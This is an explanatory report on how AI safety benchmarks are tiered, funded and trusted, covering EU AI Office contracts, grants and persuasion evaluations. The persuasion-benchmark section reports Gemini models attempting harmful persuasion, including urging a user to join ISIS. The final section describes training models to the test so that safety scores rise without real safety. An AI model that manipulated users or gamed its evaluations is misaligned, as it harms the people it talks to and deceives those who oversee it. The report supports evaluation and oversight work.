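A common way to save money is to run cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only where they seem necessary. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two tiers of tests. The proposal doesn't represent the Commission's position.

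In the first tier, every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general capabilities, along with efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. These checks might use conversations with simulated users. A model that fell below a capability threshold and showed no warning signs would generally skip further safety tests.

Models above the threshold would move to the second tier, which has more rigorous tests for specific risks, such as cyber offence or CBRN weapons. Any model intended for a sensitive use, like medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also move to the second tier, whatever its general ability. Vanschoren wants a group of experts from several fields to set the threshold and suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

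The savings depend on how often the cheap screen misses a dangerous model. Suppose the full test in the earlier example costs 1 per run and the screen costs 0.05. If the screen clears 50 of 100 models, all of them safe, it avoids 50 full tests and costs 5 to run, which saves 45. It also saves about 25 in unnecessary safeguards, because the full test would have wrongly flagged five of those 50 models.

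However, if the screen wrongly cleared one dangerous model, the expected extra loss would be 76, because the full test would have caught that model 80% of the time and catching it would have saved 95. This loss would exceed the savings of about 70.

Vanschoren recognises that a less capable model can still have dangerous tendencies, which is why the first tier includes checks for manipulation and loss of control. But Vanschoren also says testing for both risks is at an early stage, so these checks would be cheap versions of tests that are barely developed. Vanschoren's list includes TruthfulQA as a manipulation benchmark, but its questions about common misconceptions would not detect a skilled manipulator.

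The proposal would also do little to reduce testing at the largest laboratories, whose newest models would exceed any reasonable capability threshold. Smaller developers would save the most. For the large laboratories, it makes more sense to apply the tiers to each risk separately, as Mougan and colleagues do in a case study on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software.

The case study starts with HonestCyberEval, which is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against a real target. If the model succeeds, a regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive of the three. The regulator would stop requiring tests once it was confident enough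 in its estimate of the risk.

It isn't yet clear how well cheap tests predict the results of costly ones. Coefficient Giving listed this as an open research question. One way to check is to give the costly test to a random sample of the models that the cheap test doesn't flag. Without such a sample, nobody would know how many dangerous models the cheap test misses.

### Who pays for new tests

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has bought outside help on all four of the EU's compulsory risks. The total budget is €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the budgets for five, which leaves about €1.1 million for the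 sixth.

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Software and methods for testing agents | About €1.1 million |

For each of the first five lots, contractors develop risk scenarios and thresholds before they build tests. This order makes it more likely that a result can affect a decision. The contractors also build evaluation tools private to the Commission, adapt public tests, and brief the AI Office on new models and incidents. On request, they run more complex exercises such as uplift studies.

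The Commission chose its CBRN contractors by February 2026. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work by a group that includes FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. The budget averages €600,000 a year for four kinds of weapon. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot. In July, the EU AI Office (2026) was also recruiting technology specialists for its supervision and enforcement teams.

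Other governments also pay for tests. SecureBio had an earlier contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute helped fund FAR.AI in 2025.

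Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, made five grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on manipulation that supports evaluations for the EU AI Office. Another $63,000 is for a public dashboard that makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. The last two grants support policy work and coordination.

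In its *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* (2026), Schmidt Sciences asks for research on misalignment and for evaluations with "decision-relevant construct and predictive validity". This means a score should measure what its name suggests, predict behaviour in real use and help somebody make a decision. The larger grants run from $1 million to more than $5 million, according to its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

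The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a shared fund of more than $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023. Its grants have paid for work on cyberattacks, biological threats and groups of interacting agents. One project combines a benchmark with a human uplift study, so it can compare a model's score with how much the model helps people.

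The largest funding call for a single candidate gap concerns interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the $10 million fund in 2026, with support from Google.org. One of its four priorities is building realistic testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

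The main risks in these calls are CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and interacting agents, but not concentration of power. The market for new tests is probably weak here, because companies have little reason to pay for a test of their own leaders, and governments may be reluctant to pay for one that concerns officials.

### From a published gap to a funded test

Manipulation is the clearest example of a published gap that led to a funded test. In June 2025, *It's the Thought that Counts* argued that comprehensive evaluations of AI persuasion were lacking. Existing benchmarks did not measure whether a model would attempt to persuade someone of something harmful, so the researchers built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure this. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

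FAR.AI shared the results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the rate of attempts was much lower in newer versions of these companies' models, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge adds that Google built its own manipulation evaluations after the disclosure, and cites this history in explaining its $500,000 grant to FAR.AI.

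Founders Pledge gives another reason for the grant, which comes directly from comparing risk lists. It says Google was the only major laboratory to track manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework. This is true of the main voluntary frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic now list the risk in their legal ones. The case for the grant still holds, since OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation and Anthropic's main test appears saturated.

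The improvement didn't last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests about extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every persuasion request in the test. Founders Pledge mentions the earlier improvement but not this reversal. The reversal strengthens the case for testing every new model, because a fix to one version may not carry over to the next.

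Google had meanwhile tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation using methods based on its human studies. King explains that those studies measure a model's general ability to manipulate people and don't cover safeguards on topics such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. Google's tests and FAR.AI's therefore complement each other. Google's tests also raise the company's manipulation score on the five-step scale from 2 to at least 3, though only for that older model.

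The fund for interacting agents also followed published work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists three papers that inspired the fund, including the foundation's own report on multi-agent risks. The other two came from Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also back the fund.

In both cases, the people who described the gap were closely connected to the funding. FAR.AI helped identify a problem, built a test for it and then received a grant to build more. This is a sensible use of expertise, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider's list of gaps can attract funding. Even a highly ranked gap may stay unfilled if no organisation is ready to work on it.

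### Do more benchmarks make models look safer than they are?

A company can improve its score on a safety benchmark without making its model safer. It might train the model on similar questions, or fix only the examples that testers found. Yu and colleagues link this problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

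The invented example shows that trusting a test too much can be worse than having no test. Suppose the company trains its models to pass the test, and the share of dangerous models the test catches falls from 80% to 50%. If the company knows this, it ignores the test, adds safeguards to every model and loses 5, as before. If it still trusts the test, it releases half of the dangerous models without safeguards, and its expected loss rises to 5.70.

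More tests make the problem worse if they share the same weakness, because many good scores look like independent confirmation. Benchmark designers also say too little about what their tests leave out. Yu and colleagues found stated blind spots for only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks.

The objection is strongest against using good scores as reassurance. A bad score is still useful, since few companies would train a model to look dangerous. For example, Gemini 3 Pro did badly on the persuasion test even though the test had been public for months and Google knew about it. The test still revealed something that a company aiming only for a good score would have hidden.

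Private questions reduce the risk of training to the test, which is a good reason for the EU AI Office to keep its new tools private. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, and its owner may be tempted to keep using it after it is out of date. Coefficient Giving recommends that designers publish some questions, keep a representative set private, and measure the difference in scores. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably learned something about the test.

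Funders can also require a written plan for using the result before they award a grant. The plan would state which score counts as dangerous, who has agreed to act on it and what they will do. If no laboratory or regulator will sign the plan, the money may be better spent on monitoring or on fixing faults that earlier tests found.
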